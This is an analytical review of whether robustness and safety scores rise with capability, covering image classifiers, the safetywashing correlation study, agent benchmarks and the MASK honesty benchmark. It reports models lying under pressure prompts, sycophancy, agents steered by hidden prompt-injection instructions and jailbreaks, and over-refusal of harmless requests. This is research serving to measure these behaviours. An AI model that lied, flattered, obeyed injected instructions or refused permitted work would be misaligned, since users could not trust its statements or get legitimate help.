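In a hypothetical example, accuracy on changed data follows a trend of 1.1 times ordinary accuracy minus 20 points. A standard model fits this trend, with 90% ordinary accuracy and 79% on changed data. After its developers apply a robustness method, it scores 80% and 71%. The trend predicts 68% on changed data for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, so the model's effective robustness is +3 points. But the method also lowered the model's accuracy on changed data by 8 points. Taori and colleagues call this change relative robustness. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

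Whether robustness improved between AlexNet and the best model of 2018 depends on how it is measured. Accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test rose from 44.0% to 72.2%. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as the ratio of new to original accuracy, which rose from 0.78 to 0.87. Effective robustness did not rise, since both models lie within two points of the straight line relating new accuracy to original accuracy. The later model's higher accuracy on new photographs is therefore no evidence that six years of research had found a way to make classifiers robust other than by making them more accurate.

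Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Some conditions involved natural changes, such as new photographs or neighbouring video frames, and others involved synthetic changes to existing images, such as noise, blur, simulated snow or adversarial attacks. Many methods gave effective robustness to synthetic changes, but little of it transferred to natural ones. Across the models with non-standard training, effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks.

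Robustness to attacks carried over somewhat to video, where a model has to classify every one of a set of nearly identical frames correctly. On one video test, models trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, which means they did better than the trend predicted. But their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, so they still did worse than the ordinary versions of the same models.

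### Training data and CLIP

The main exception in the study by Taori and colleagues was training on larger and more varied data. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of 1,000 was 2.1 points above the trend on the rebuilt test, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were about 1.5 points above it. Quantity alone was not enough, since another network trained on 300 million images was slightly below the trend. Cutting the standard training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size reduced accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

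CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text, can sort images into categories without training on examples of them. A user describes each category in words, and the model finds the best match. Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models in this way on CIFAR-10 and its newly collected version, and both were also slightly above the trend line.

One reason is that a model trained on CIFAR-10 learns patterns specific to that dataset, which help more on the original test than on new images. CLIP had not been fitted to CIFAR-10, so it didn't have this advantage on the original test. Broad training data can't be the whole explanation, because models trained only on ImageNet were even further above the line when Miller and colleagues applied them to CIFAR-10 without further training. Training just a final layer on top of CLIP for the task moved it closer to the line.

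Varied training data probably helps when it includes the kind of variation the model will meet later. Pretraining on ImageNet changed the trend for wildlife photographs but not for satellite images. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet helps with photographs from cameras in new places because it contains objects seen from many angles, whereas satellite images are always taken from above. If they are right, two models with the same benchmark score can differ in robustness because of their training data, which the score doesn't show.

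### Where the line breaks

The correlation fails under some changes in the data. The Camelyon17 dataset tests whether models can detect breast cancer that has spread, using tissue images from several hospitals. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals they had trained on ranged from about 50% accuracy, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. This is an example of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. Robustness matters much more in this setting than in classifying ordinary photographs.

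Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found an inverse relation in the same data. In-distribution (ID) data is like the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data is unlike it. They retrained the last layer of each of ten trained networks from ten random starting points, for one to ten passes through the data, making 1,000 models. Within nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate on hospitals in the training data were less accurate on the new one. They also found inverse relations in four of five other datasets.

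This happens because models rely on shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. These shortcuts raise accuracy on familiar data and lower it on data where they are misleading.

The choice of models could have led earlier studies to miss the inverse relation. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the relation disappeared because differences between the networks hid it within each one.

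The result is compatible with a positive correlation across a wide range of models. In the hospital data, the inverse relation among the normally trained versions appeared only over a narrow range of ordinary accuracy. When Teney and colleagues deliberately trained more varied models, they saw both rising and falling patterns, which suggests that as ordinary accuracy increases, accuracy on the new hospital improves up to a point and then declines. As with underspecification, the risk is greatest when developers choose between versions with similar ordinary scores.

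Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the relation can reverse when some training labels are wrong, the model memorises them, and the data contain many irrelevant features or a misleading shortcut. To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use features unrelated to the task. This may do little harm on ordinary test data, but the effects add up if a change in the data pushes many of those features in a harmful direction.

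They tested this with more than 400 networks on satellite images, in which they had made the region a misleading clue to the label. When they also corrupted each label with a probability of 50% and trained the networks until they fitted every training example, the more accurate networks did worse on changed data. With clean labels, the more accurate networks did better on changed data despite the misleading clue. This was also true, though the relation was weaker, when the networks did not fully fit the corrupted labels, for instance because training stopped early.

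The experiment shows that the reversal can happen, but not that it is common, because a corruption rate of 50% is extreme. More data might not prevent it. In a simpler, artificial task with noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy on changed data.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) also points to misleading clues as the source of trouble. It compares methods for predicting how well models will perform on changed data. The methods failed on datasets where a category strongly coincided with an irrelevant attribute. When the groups in the data lacked such a coincidence, the methods did not fail, and the average rank correlations between predicted and actual performance were 0.64 to 0.79. This tests prediction methods rather than the line itself, but it suggests that forecasts of robustness are least reliable where models can rely on a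 shortcut.

### Adversarial attacks

Natural changes and deliberate attacks give very different results. Miller and colleagues explain the line with a theory in which the change moves the data in a random direction. When the data have many dimensions, a random direction is almost unrelated to the features that any particular classifier relies on, so accuracy after the change depends almost entirely on accuracy before it. This explanation does not apply to an attacker who knows the classifier and can choose the most harmful direction.

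RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks how well classifiers withstand such attacks. Its main CIFAR-10 table uses the usual limit of about 0.031 per pixel. The standard test is AutoAttack, a set of several attacks. Four entries in the RobustBench standings have nearly the same ordinary accuracy:

| Place | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 18 | 93.69% | 63.89% |
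| 97 | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| 99 (no defence) | 94.78% | 0.00% |

The leading entry dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place. These four models would be in the reverse order if ranked by ordinary accuracy.

The tables in the software package for *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, include 29 ImageNet models with some defence against attacks. The rank correlation between their ordinary accuracy and their accuracy under attack is 0.91. But the undefended model in the same table gets nothing right under attack, even though its ordinary accuracy of 76.52% is higher than that of 19 of the 29. The two kinds of accuracy are correlated among models whose developers worked on both, perhaps because better architectures and more data help with both.

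Scale does seem to help once developers train against attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that adversarial training on a web-scale dataset beat the previous ImageNet record for accuracy under this type of attack by 11.4 points. Even defended models with similar ordinary accuracy can differ widely in their accuracy under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists two ImageNet models with ordinary accuracies of 75.3% and 75.0% on a sample of 1,000 images. Under attack, they scored 38.8% and 53.6%.

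Defences also still reduce accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 30 defended ImageNet models with published results for ordinary versions of the same architectures and found the defended ones 8.5 points less accurate on average. The loss has probably shrunk, since the average ordinary accuracy of new defended models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. But the best ordinary classifier had reached 91.0% by then, so a developer competing on ordinary accuracy alone would still have had good reason to leave the defence out.

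A classifier trained to resist attacks may not resist other changes to an image. Croce and colleagues give an example in which an undefended CIFAR-10 model classified 74.4% of images correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three models trained to resist attacks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average across the full set of image corruptions, but a single "robustness" score would hide this weakness.

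Accuracy under attack is also harder to measure than accuracy on a fixed set of new photographs, because a better attack can always lower it. RobustBench lists one defence that scored 71.28% against AutoAttack and 64.20% under a stronger evaluation, and another that fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The leading models' figures are likewise only upper limits on their accuracy under the best possible attack.

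### Scope of the evidence

These studies establish a stable association between ordinary accuracy and one kind of robustness, performance under natural changes, for the models and changes tested. A hospital that buys a classifier can't tell from the benchmark score whether its own images differ from the training data as the rebuilt ImageNet test did or as Camelyon17 did, so it has to test the classifier on those images.

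The association is also not direct evidence about honesty or controllability. An image classifier is not given instructions and has no reason to mislead anyone, so its mistakes under changed conditions are failures of capability. That may be why natural robustness follows accuracy so closely, and it is a reason not to expect properties that depend on a model's tendencies to do so.

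## Correlations across language models

Comparing many language models can show whether honesty and controllability rise with capability, as natural robustness does in image classifiers. Ren and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind in their 2024 study of safetywashing. Their main results come from open models released in 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, which newer models have since superseded.

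### The capabilities score

Ren and colleagues began with a table of scores. Each row was one of 26 chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, and each column was one of 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, WinoGrande and a set of school mathematics problems. They standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.

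They then used principal component analysis to turn the twelve standardised scores, z₁ to z₁₂, into one number per model:

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The method picks the weights w that spread the models out as much as possible while keeping the sum of the squared weights equal to 1. The resulting weighted sum is the first principal component. Benchmarks that agree well with the rest get larger weights. Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored lowest, at −7.56. A plain average would probably give similar results, as a co-author says in the discussion under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post about the study.

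The capabilities score accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results. This share depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate with one another. If every pair of b benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component would account for (1 + (b − 1)r)/b of the variance. The average correlation between the twelve capability benchmarks was 0.675, for which the formula gives 70%, close to the actual figure. A separate analysis of 27 base models, which had been through pretraining only, gave 78.3%. Among the base models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.965 with the amount of computation used in training, so the more capable models in this study were largely those trained with more computation.

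Ren and colleagues scored each safety test so that higher meant safer, then computed its rank correlation with the capabilities score. They call a correlation below 0.40 low. A safety test that correlates with capability at about 0.675 is no more distinct from the capability benchmarks than those benchmarks are from one another.

### Which safety scores rose with capability

| Test | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
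|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | It picks the truth over a common misconception | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | An AI judge likes its replies | 0.79 |
| IFEval | It follows checkable instructions, such as word counts | 0.58 |
| RuLES Red Team | It keeps to a rule when a user tries to trick it | 0.16 |
| Three bias tests | It avoids stereotypes and treats groups alike | −0.37 to 0.33 |
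| Three sets of jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to extract forbidden content | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids unethical choices in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP | It lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.88 to −0.81 |

About half of the tests that Ren and colleagues examined correlated highly with capability. The tests with the highest correlations are mostly ones that a model can pass by knowing more. ETHICS, for example, tests whether a model can tell right from wrong, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it does. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and propensity, but warn against using it to predict a test's correlation without measuring. The sycophancy correlation was almost the same for base models (−0.66), so chat training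 is probably not its main cause.

WMDP is a special case because it tests knowledge of hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security and inverts the score, so a model that learns more science will almost automatically do worse. The strong negative correlation is a reason for concern about misuse, but it is not evidence that capable models are more inclined to cause harm.

The instruction-following tests are the study's best evidence on controllability. RuLES tests whether a model follows stated rules in 14 text-based scenarios. The correlation between capability and rule-following was 0.42 when the test was straightforward, 0.24 when the user made unrelated requests, and 0.16 when the user tried to trick the model into breaking the rule. Capability seems to help a model follow rules, but much less when the user tries to make it break them. Measurement noise could explain part of the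 decline, though, since it pulls any correlation towards zero.

A benchmark's correlation with capability can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the questions. When models answered TruthfulQA's questions in their own words, truthfulness alone had a correlation of 0.33 with capability. The correlation was 0.73 when answers also had to be informative. A weak model can avoid falsehoods by answering "no comment", which counts as truthful but not as informative. Neither version isolates honesty, so later tests such as MASK first establish what a model believes.

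A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can be used for safetywashing. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one part where the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model may rely on a stereotype, and another where the text does contain it. The second part is essentially a reading test included for comparison, and its correlation with capability was 0.77, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models. The science exam GPQA had a correlation of 0.78. Its creators hoped it would help researchers learn to supervise systems that know more than human experts, but a model can raise its score just by getting better at science.

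Ren and colleagues attribute only part of this to bad faith. They describe companies that want to look responsible and researchers who present capability work as safety work to win grants. But they also describe a habit of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety research.

The correlations in the middle of the table are less certain than those at the ends. Even if the 26 models were independent, a correlation of −0.28 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.1. They were not independent, since they came from only eight developers and eight of the models were different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

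### Fixed tests and fresh attacks

The correlation between adversarial robustness and capability depended on the type of test. AdvGLUE alters the questions of an ordinary language test to make models fail, for instance by adding typos or irrelevant sentences. Its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with capability, about the same as the 0.62 for the unaltered questions. Scores on jailbreak tests correlated negatively with capability.

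Ren and colleagues found the same contrast in image classifiers. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, had a rank correlation of 0.98 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy under a gradient attack, which uses a classifier's own internal calculations to find the small change in an image that most increases its error, had a correlation of −0.42 with ordinary accuracy. Better models eventually do well on a fixed set of hard cases, but a gradient attack searches for new weaknesses in each model.

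This explains the 0.98 well, but the −0.42 depends on which classifiers Ren and colleagues compared. Among the defended ImageNet models on RobustBench, the same correlation is +0.91. Both figures can be right because the two sets of models differ. About four-fifths of the classifiers in Ren and colleagues' attack test were versions of just four networks, trained against attacks of different types and strengths. Models in such a set differ mainly in how much ordinary accuracy their developers gave up for protection, so a negative correlation is expected. The RobustBench models have different architectures and were trained on different amounts of data, but their developers were all trying to resist the same attack.

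### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration improved with accuracy by one common measure but not by another. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a model gives a group of answers with confidence c, and a share a of them are right. The average squared difference in the group is a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c², which rearranges to:

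(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The first part, the calibration term, is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second, the refinement term, depends only on the share of answers in the group that are right. It is largest when half are right and zero when all or none are. The Brier score is the sum of the two terms, averaged over all groups. RMS (root mean square) calibration error is the square root of the averaged calibration term alone.

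Take two invented models that always state the same confidence:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 |
| B | 90% | 99% | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.098 | 0.09 |

Suppose Model A is perfectly calibrated, while Model B is 99% confident in its answers but gets only 90% of them right. Model B still has a much better Brier score. The calibration term squares the gap between confidence and accuracy, so even a gap of ten percentage points adds only 0.01. Raising accuracy from 60% to 90% lowers the refinement term by 0.15, which easily outweighs this.

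Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between MMLU accuracy and calibration measured by the Brier score, but only 0.201 when they used RMS calibration error. For ImageNet classifiers, the correlations were 0.985 and 0.152. A company that reports falling Brier scores across its releases could therefore be reporting little more than rising accuracy. Chat training made calibration worse, with RMS calibration error averaging 11.5% higher in chat models than in base models.

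They recommend RMS calibration error for comparing models, and it is the better choice for isolating calibration, although it still had a correlation of 0.48 with accuracy on one common-sense test, above their threshold for a low correlation. But the Brier score's refinement term is also useful, because it reflects whether stated confidence helps a user decide which answers to trust. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has an RMS calibration error of zero, and so does one that reports 100% on its right answers and 0% on its wrong ones. The first model has a Brier score of 0.25, and the second has a score of 0.

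### Developer effort as a confounder

If the companies with the most capable models also spend the most on safety, capability and safety will rise together across models even if capability does nothing for safety, or harms it. Take two invented developers with three models each:

| Developer | Capability | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 34 |
| X | 50 | 32 |
| X | 60 | 30 |
| Y | 70 | 74 |
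| Y | 80 | 72 |
| Y | 90 | 70 |

Within each company, the more capable model is always less safe, so the rank correlation between capability and safety is −1, but across all six models it is +0.54. If Y's safety training adds 46 points to the safety score of each of its models, all six would lie on a single falling line without that training. A customer choosing among the six can still use the positive correlation, because the more capable models tend to be safer. But if X builds a larger model and changes nothing else, it should expect a lower safety score.

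In the discussion of adamk and colleagues' post, a reader, shash42, objected that the correlations may reflect how AI has developed more than the tests themselves. The bias could also run the other way if developers start removing hazardous knowledge from their strongest models, because WMDP scores would then begin to rise with capability. shash42 added that someone could make a benchmark look independent of capability by choosing which models to include.

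adamk accepted that the correlations don't show cause and effect and may not hold for later models. The reply defends them as a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow, and suggests computing them within one class of models, or even one family, so that training methods differ less. Ren and colleagues took a step in this direction by analysing base and chat models separately. For jailbreak prompts written by people, the correlation between resistance and capability was −0.79 in base models but −0.31 in chat models.

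Base models have had no training in refusal, so their correlation of −0.79 is close to the effect of capability alone. Part of it probably reflects competence, since a weak base model that can't write usable instructions for a crime is counted as having resisted the attack. Safety training evidently weakened this correlation a lot. But that training varies between developers, so the chat models' correlation of −0.31 reflects both capability and differences in training.

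Later work confirms that the choice of developers matters. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving out one developer's models could move the correlation between two safety tests anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages, which allows each model to be compared with itself and so rules out differences in overall safety effort between developers. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, attacks succeeded less often where accuracy on a translated version of MMLU was higher, with a correlation of −0.47. After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. A model that scored unusually well on MMLU in some language, relative to both averages, was no harder to attack in that language. However, skill in a particular language is narrower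 than general capability.

### Correlation, slope and good news

A rank correlation also leaves out the size of the change. Imagine ten models that score between 50.0 and 50.9 on a safety test, in exact order of capability. The correlation is 1, but no company could advertise a gain of less than one point as a breakthrough, and a safety method that added ten points would stand out at once. The forum user nostalgebraist made this point about the study, arguing that a test lends itself to safetywashing if scores rise a lot with capability. That is a matter of the slope of the line through the data:

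slope = correlation × (standard deviation of safety scores / standard deviation of capability scores)

(The formula uses the ordinary correlation, not the rank correlation.) adamk largely agreed, and said the paper focused on correlations to have one standard measure for every benchmark. The paper does mention slopes in places. MACHIAVELLI scores hardly differed between models, so the benchmark's correlation of −0.50 describes a small decline. On TruthfulQA, the slope was about a quarter steeper for chat models than for base models.

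A high correlation can also be good news. If a test really measures a safety property and scores rise steeply with capability, the problem will probably shrink as models improve. Ren and colleagues make this argument and conclude that safety researchers should leave such problems to capabilities researchers and work on those that will remain. They call this a bitter lesson for safety research, after the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods that make good use of growing computing power tend to overtake more ingenious methods that don't.

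adamk and colleagues go further and describe the ideal as training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. This sits a little awkwardly with the study's advice to design benchmarks that don't correlate with capability, because a successful method of this sort would turn a well-designed benchmark into a highly correlated one. The advice makes sense if a low correlation marks a problem that still needs work, and not a problem that matters more. Whether safety research should be defined by its independence from capability is a more contested question.

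The correlations can also change as models improve. adamk and colleagues noted that TruthfulQA scores seemed to depend less on scale among weaker models, and thought it reasonable to predict that resistance to sycophancy would eventually start to rise with capability too.

### Later comparisons

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later check on the earlier study. It tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks, excluding those that were saturated or gave unreliable rankings. The results broadly agree with the earlier study. More capable models scored higher on ethics tests but tended to do worse on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held in separate analyses of models from before and after October 2024, which makes it less likely that the 2024 results were specific to one generation of models.

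Desai and colleagues also found that models which refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. A rise in refusals can therefore look like progress on one safety test and failure on another, regardless of any change in capability.

Studies of models acting as agents have often found weak correlations between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' ratings in a public chatbot arena and the safety of their propensities. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and one of the worst propensity scores. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which attackers hid instructions in material that an agent would read. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against models with higher GPQA scores, but the correlation of −0.31 was not statistically significant.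 Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against larger models, with rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Across companies, a model's family and training seemed to matter more than its capability.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LPS-BENCH*, found a clearer positive relation in computer-use agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. They tested 13 models on 570 cases with simulated tools. In some, an ordinary user gave vague or faulty instructions, and in others, an adversarial user tried to steer the agent into harm. A run counted as safe only if every step was safe. Models that were better at following instructions had a larger share of safe runs, and Chen and colleagues name safety tuning and better reasoning as likely reasons.

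Their results point towards safety tuning as the explanation for the differences between models. Against adversarial users, DeepSeek-V3.2 was safe in only 6% of runs, although it is vastly more capable than Llama 3.1 8B, which was safe in 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in 96%, so comparing it with Llama alone would suggest a strong effect of capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was safe in 39% of runs, against 9% for the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 was safe in 31% and its immediate successor, GPT-5.1, in 82%, which is probably too large a jump for capability alone to explain.

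When a user left out important details, the agent was supposed to ask about them or hold off instead of guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model overall, behaved safely in only 6% of these cases, and the average for all 13 models was 7%. An overall safe rate would hide this failure, which can occur without an attack on the agent.

In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about advice. They wrote 400 requests for help from people whose circumstances rule out the usual solutions, such as a doctoral student in the United States who cannot attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. The requests only hint at the obstacle. An AI judge rated the replies of 15 models from 1 to 5 on criteria including the safety of the advice and whether the person could act on it. The second rating, which the study calls "Capability", measures the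 feasibility of the advice rather than general capability.

No model averaged more than 3.1 for safety. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on feasibility but 0.09 lower on safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on feasibility but only 0.11 higher on safety. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3.08 on safety, up from 2.59 for GPT-5.5, mostly because its advice was less likely to lead to physical harm. The risk that its advice would bring punishment from a family, employer or community fell much less.

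Across all 15 models, the scores published by Iranmanesh and colleagues give a rank correlation of 0.87 between feasibility and safety, so their summary that safety doesn't follow capability is too strong. Among the eight models with the most feasible advice, though, the correlation is only 0.16. The weakest models give advice that is both useless and dangerous, and improving from that level raises both scores. Further gains in feasibility have brought little safety. As with the image classifiers, a correlation over a wide range of models is a poor guide to choosing between the best ones.

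Whether more capable models are more robust again depends on the measure. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models 25 tasks from each of two agent benchmarks, then repeated the tasks with some of the agent's information missing, irrelevant or wrong. They measured robustness by the share of its original score that each model lost. More capable models lost somewhat less, but the relation was weak and not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point on a general capability index, but on a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, Pro lost 4% of its score and Flash lost 47%.

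Robustness can instead be measured as the score a model still achieves when its information is faulty. Calculated from Xu and colleagues' published results, the rank correlation between original and disturbed scores is 0.65 on the professional tasks and 0.98 on the other benchmark, which involves long tasks across many software applications. On that second benchmark, agents with higher original scores also tended to lose a smaller share of them. The five that scored 28 or more out of 100 lost between 12% and 28% of their original scores, while the three that scored 16 or less lost between 41% and 56%. On the professional tasks, the original score did not predict the loss well. The agent with the highest score lost the largest share of it, and the agent with the lowest score lost the smallest.

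## Tests that separate honesty from knowledge

Many honesty tests measure knowledge, so a correlation between their scores and capability is little evidence that more capable models are more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, give the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which the company described its honesty evaluations as checking whether the model gives accurate and factual information. A model can pass such a test by knowing more, and an honest model can fail it because its beliefs are wrong.

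### The history of TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA asks questions that many people would answer wrongly, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Among early language models, the larger ones did worse on it because they repeated popular misconceptions more often. Even larger models later reversed the trend, and by 2024 the multiple-choice version was among the safety tests most strongly correlated with capability.

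Knowledge alone could produce both trends. A small model may avoid the myth about knuckles only because its answer is too vague or confused to contain it. A larger model has learned enough to repeat the myth, and an even larger one has learned that it is false. The score falls and then rises, but the test neither checks whether the models' answers match their beliefs nor gives them a reason to say something else. Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for MASK, notes that a very knowledgeable model could get a perfect score on a test of this kind and still be willing to deceive users.

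The reversal is also a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from smaller models to larger ones. Anyone who had extended the early TruthfulQA results to larger models would have predicted the opposite of what happened.

### How MASK works

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) measures honesty by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. It has 1,500 items, of which 1,000 are public and 500 are private, so that its developers can notice if companies tune models to the public ones. Each item is built around a proposition with a known truth value, T. One proposition is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, which is true, since it was 11.4%. The test then goes as follows:

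1. Testers ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, B. If not, the model has "no belief" on this item.
2. Separately, testers give the model a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where a false answer would be useful. The reply contains the model's statement, S.
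3. Another language model reads the replies and decides which answer to the proposition each one commits to. A reply like "some people say" commits to nothing and counts as evasion.
4. A program compares the results. Accuracy is agreement between B and T, and honesty is agreement between S and B. If S contradicts B, the model has lied.

Suppose the pressure prompt asks for a press release on behalf of a politician who would like poverty to look lower than it was. There are four possible combinations:

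| Belief (B) | Press release (S) | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

A test that only checked the press release against the facts would pass the models in the first and last rows, even though the last one tried to mislead the reader and told the truth by mistake. It would fail the model in the third row, which made an honest error.

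People wrote the pressure prompts by hand because automatically generated ones were repetitive and low-quality. They avoided openly telling the model to lie, and they left out silly or obviously fictional scenarios. They also avoided mentioning new evidence, since a model that revises its belief in response to evidence is not lying. The prompts fall into six types. In one, the model's instructions privately give it a fact and encourage it to tell the user something else, so testers don't need to ask what it believes. In others, the model has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or gets a chance to repeat a false claim it made earlier.

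### The 2025 results

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Of the ten in their main table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 27% of items, and Grok 2 lied most often, on 63%. No model was explicitly honest half the time. The paper's text gives the highest rate of explicit honesty as 46%, but its full results list 47.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Among 27 of the models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but also to lie more often. The rank correlation with training computation was +0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty.

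Repeating the pressure prompts raised the share of items on which the models lied at least once. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of items with one attempt per prompt and on 63% with ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share rose from 26.6% to 42.1%.

Several checks suggest that MASK measures more than confusion. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its previous answer had been true, its replies matched the test's verdict in 83.6% of the cases where that verdict was clear. They also asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, some involving honest or dishonest acts, such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report. Models whose choices placed a higher value on honesty lied less on MASK.

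Two methods also improved honesty without training a more capable model, though neither came close to eliminating lies. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score of Llama 2 7B by 12.2 points and that of Llama 2 13B by 8.8. Adjusting the models' internal activations towards those of a model prompted to be honest raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively.

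### How much of the negative correlation is real

MASK's honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of items on which the model lies, so evading or having no belief raises the score as much as answering honestly. A reader commenting on the forum post that announced *The MASK Benchmark* objected that this exaggerates the decline in honesty, because weak models often have no consistent belief to contradict. The effect is clear in the results for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which come in seven sizes. The last column, calculated from the published figures, excludes items where the model evaded or had no belief.

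| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Honest | Lied | Evaded or no belief | Honest, as a share of honest and lying answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 16% | 15% | 69% | 51% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 26% | 27% | 47% | 49% |
| 3 | 47% | 31% | 34% | 36% | 48% |
| 7 | 52% | 29% | 39% | 32% | 43% |
| 14 | 64% | 27% | 48% | 26% | 36% |
| 32 | 64% | 29% | 44% | 27% | 40% |
| 72 | 66% | 23% | 49% | 28% | 32% |

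The smallest model has by far the lowest lying rate, but it was also honest less often than any of the others. Most of the rise in lying from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters comes from models forming beliefs that they can contradict. This doesn't explain the whole rise, because the share in the last column also falls, mainly among the larger models. Some of that fall may still be due to competence, since a very weak model that half ignores the pressure prompt will match its own belief on about half of yes-or-no questions by chance.

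Ren and colleagues tried a similar correction, removing the items on which a model had no belief but keeping evasions. The correlation between honesty and training computation weakened but stayed negative. When they also counted a model as honest only if it never lied in ten attempts, the correlation disappeared. In the post announcing *The MASK Benchmark*, they say they are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it falls.

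Even that weaker conclusion depends on which models are compared. Across all 32 models in the published 2025 results, the rank correlation between accuracy and the honesty score is −0.55. Among the 16 less accurate models it is −0.83, but among the 16 more accurate ones it is +0.57, or +0.40 without Anthropic's two models. Weak models seem to lie more as they improve because they gain beliefs and get better at complying with pressure prompts. Stronger models mostly have beliefs already, so differences in training probably matter more among them.

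### Other limits of MASK

Many pressure prompts give the model a role, such as a press officer, and some ask for text meant for other people. A model that writes false copy for a client may be treating the job as role-play or ghostwriting, without any tendency to deceive the person it is talking to. Ren and colleagues chose scenarios in which someone could plausibly use the text to deceive, but they didn't separately check whether the model intended to deceive anyone. A high lying rate is bad news either way, because it means the model will produce falsehoods it recognises as such, but it is less clear that the model will lie to a user who wants the truth.

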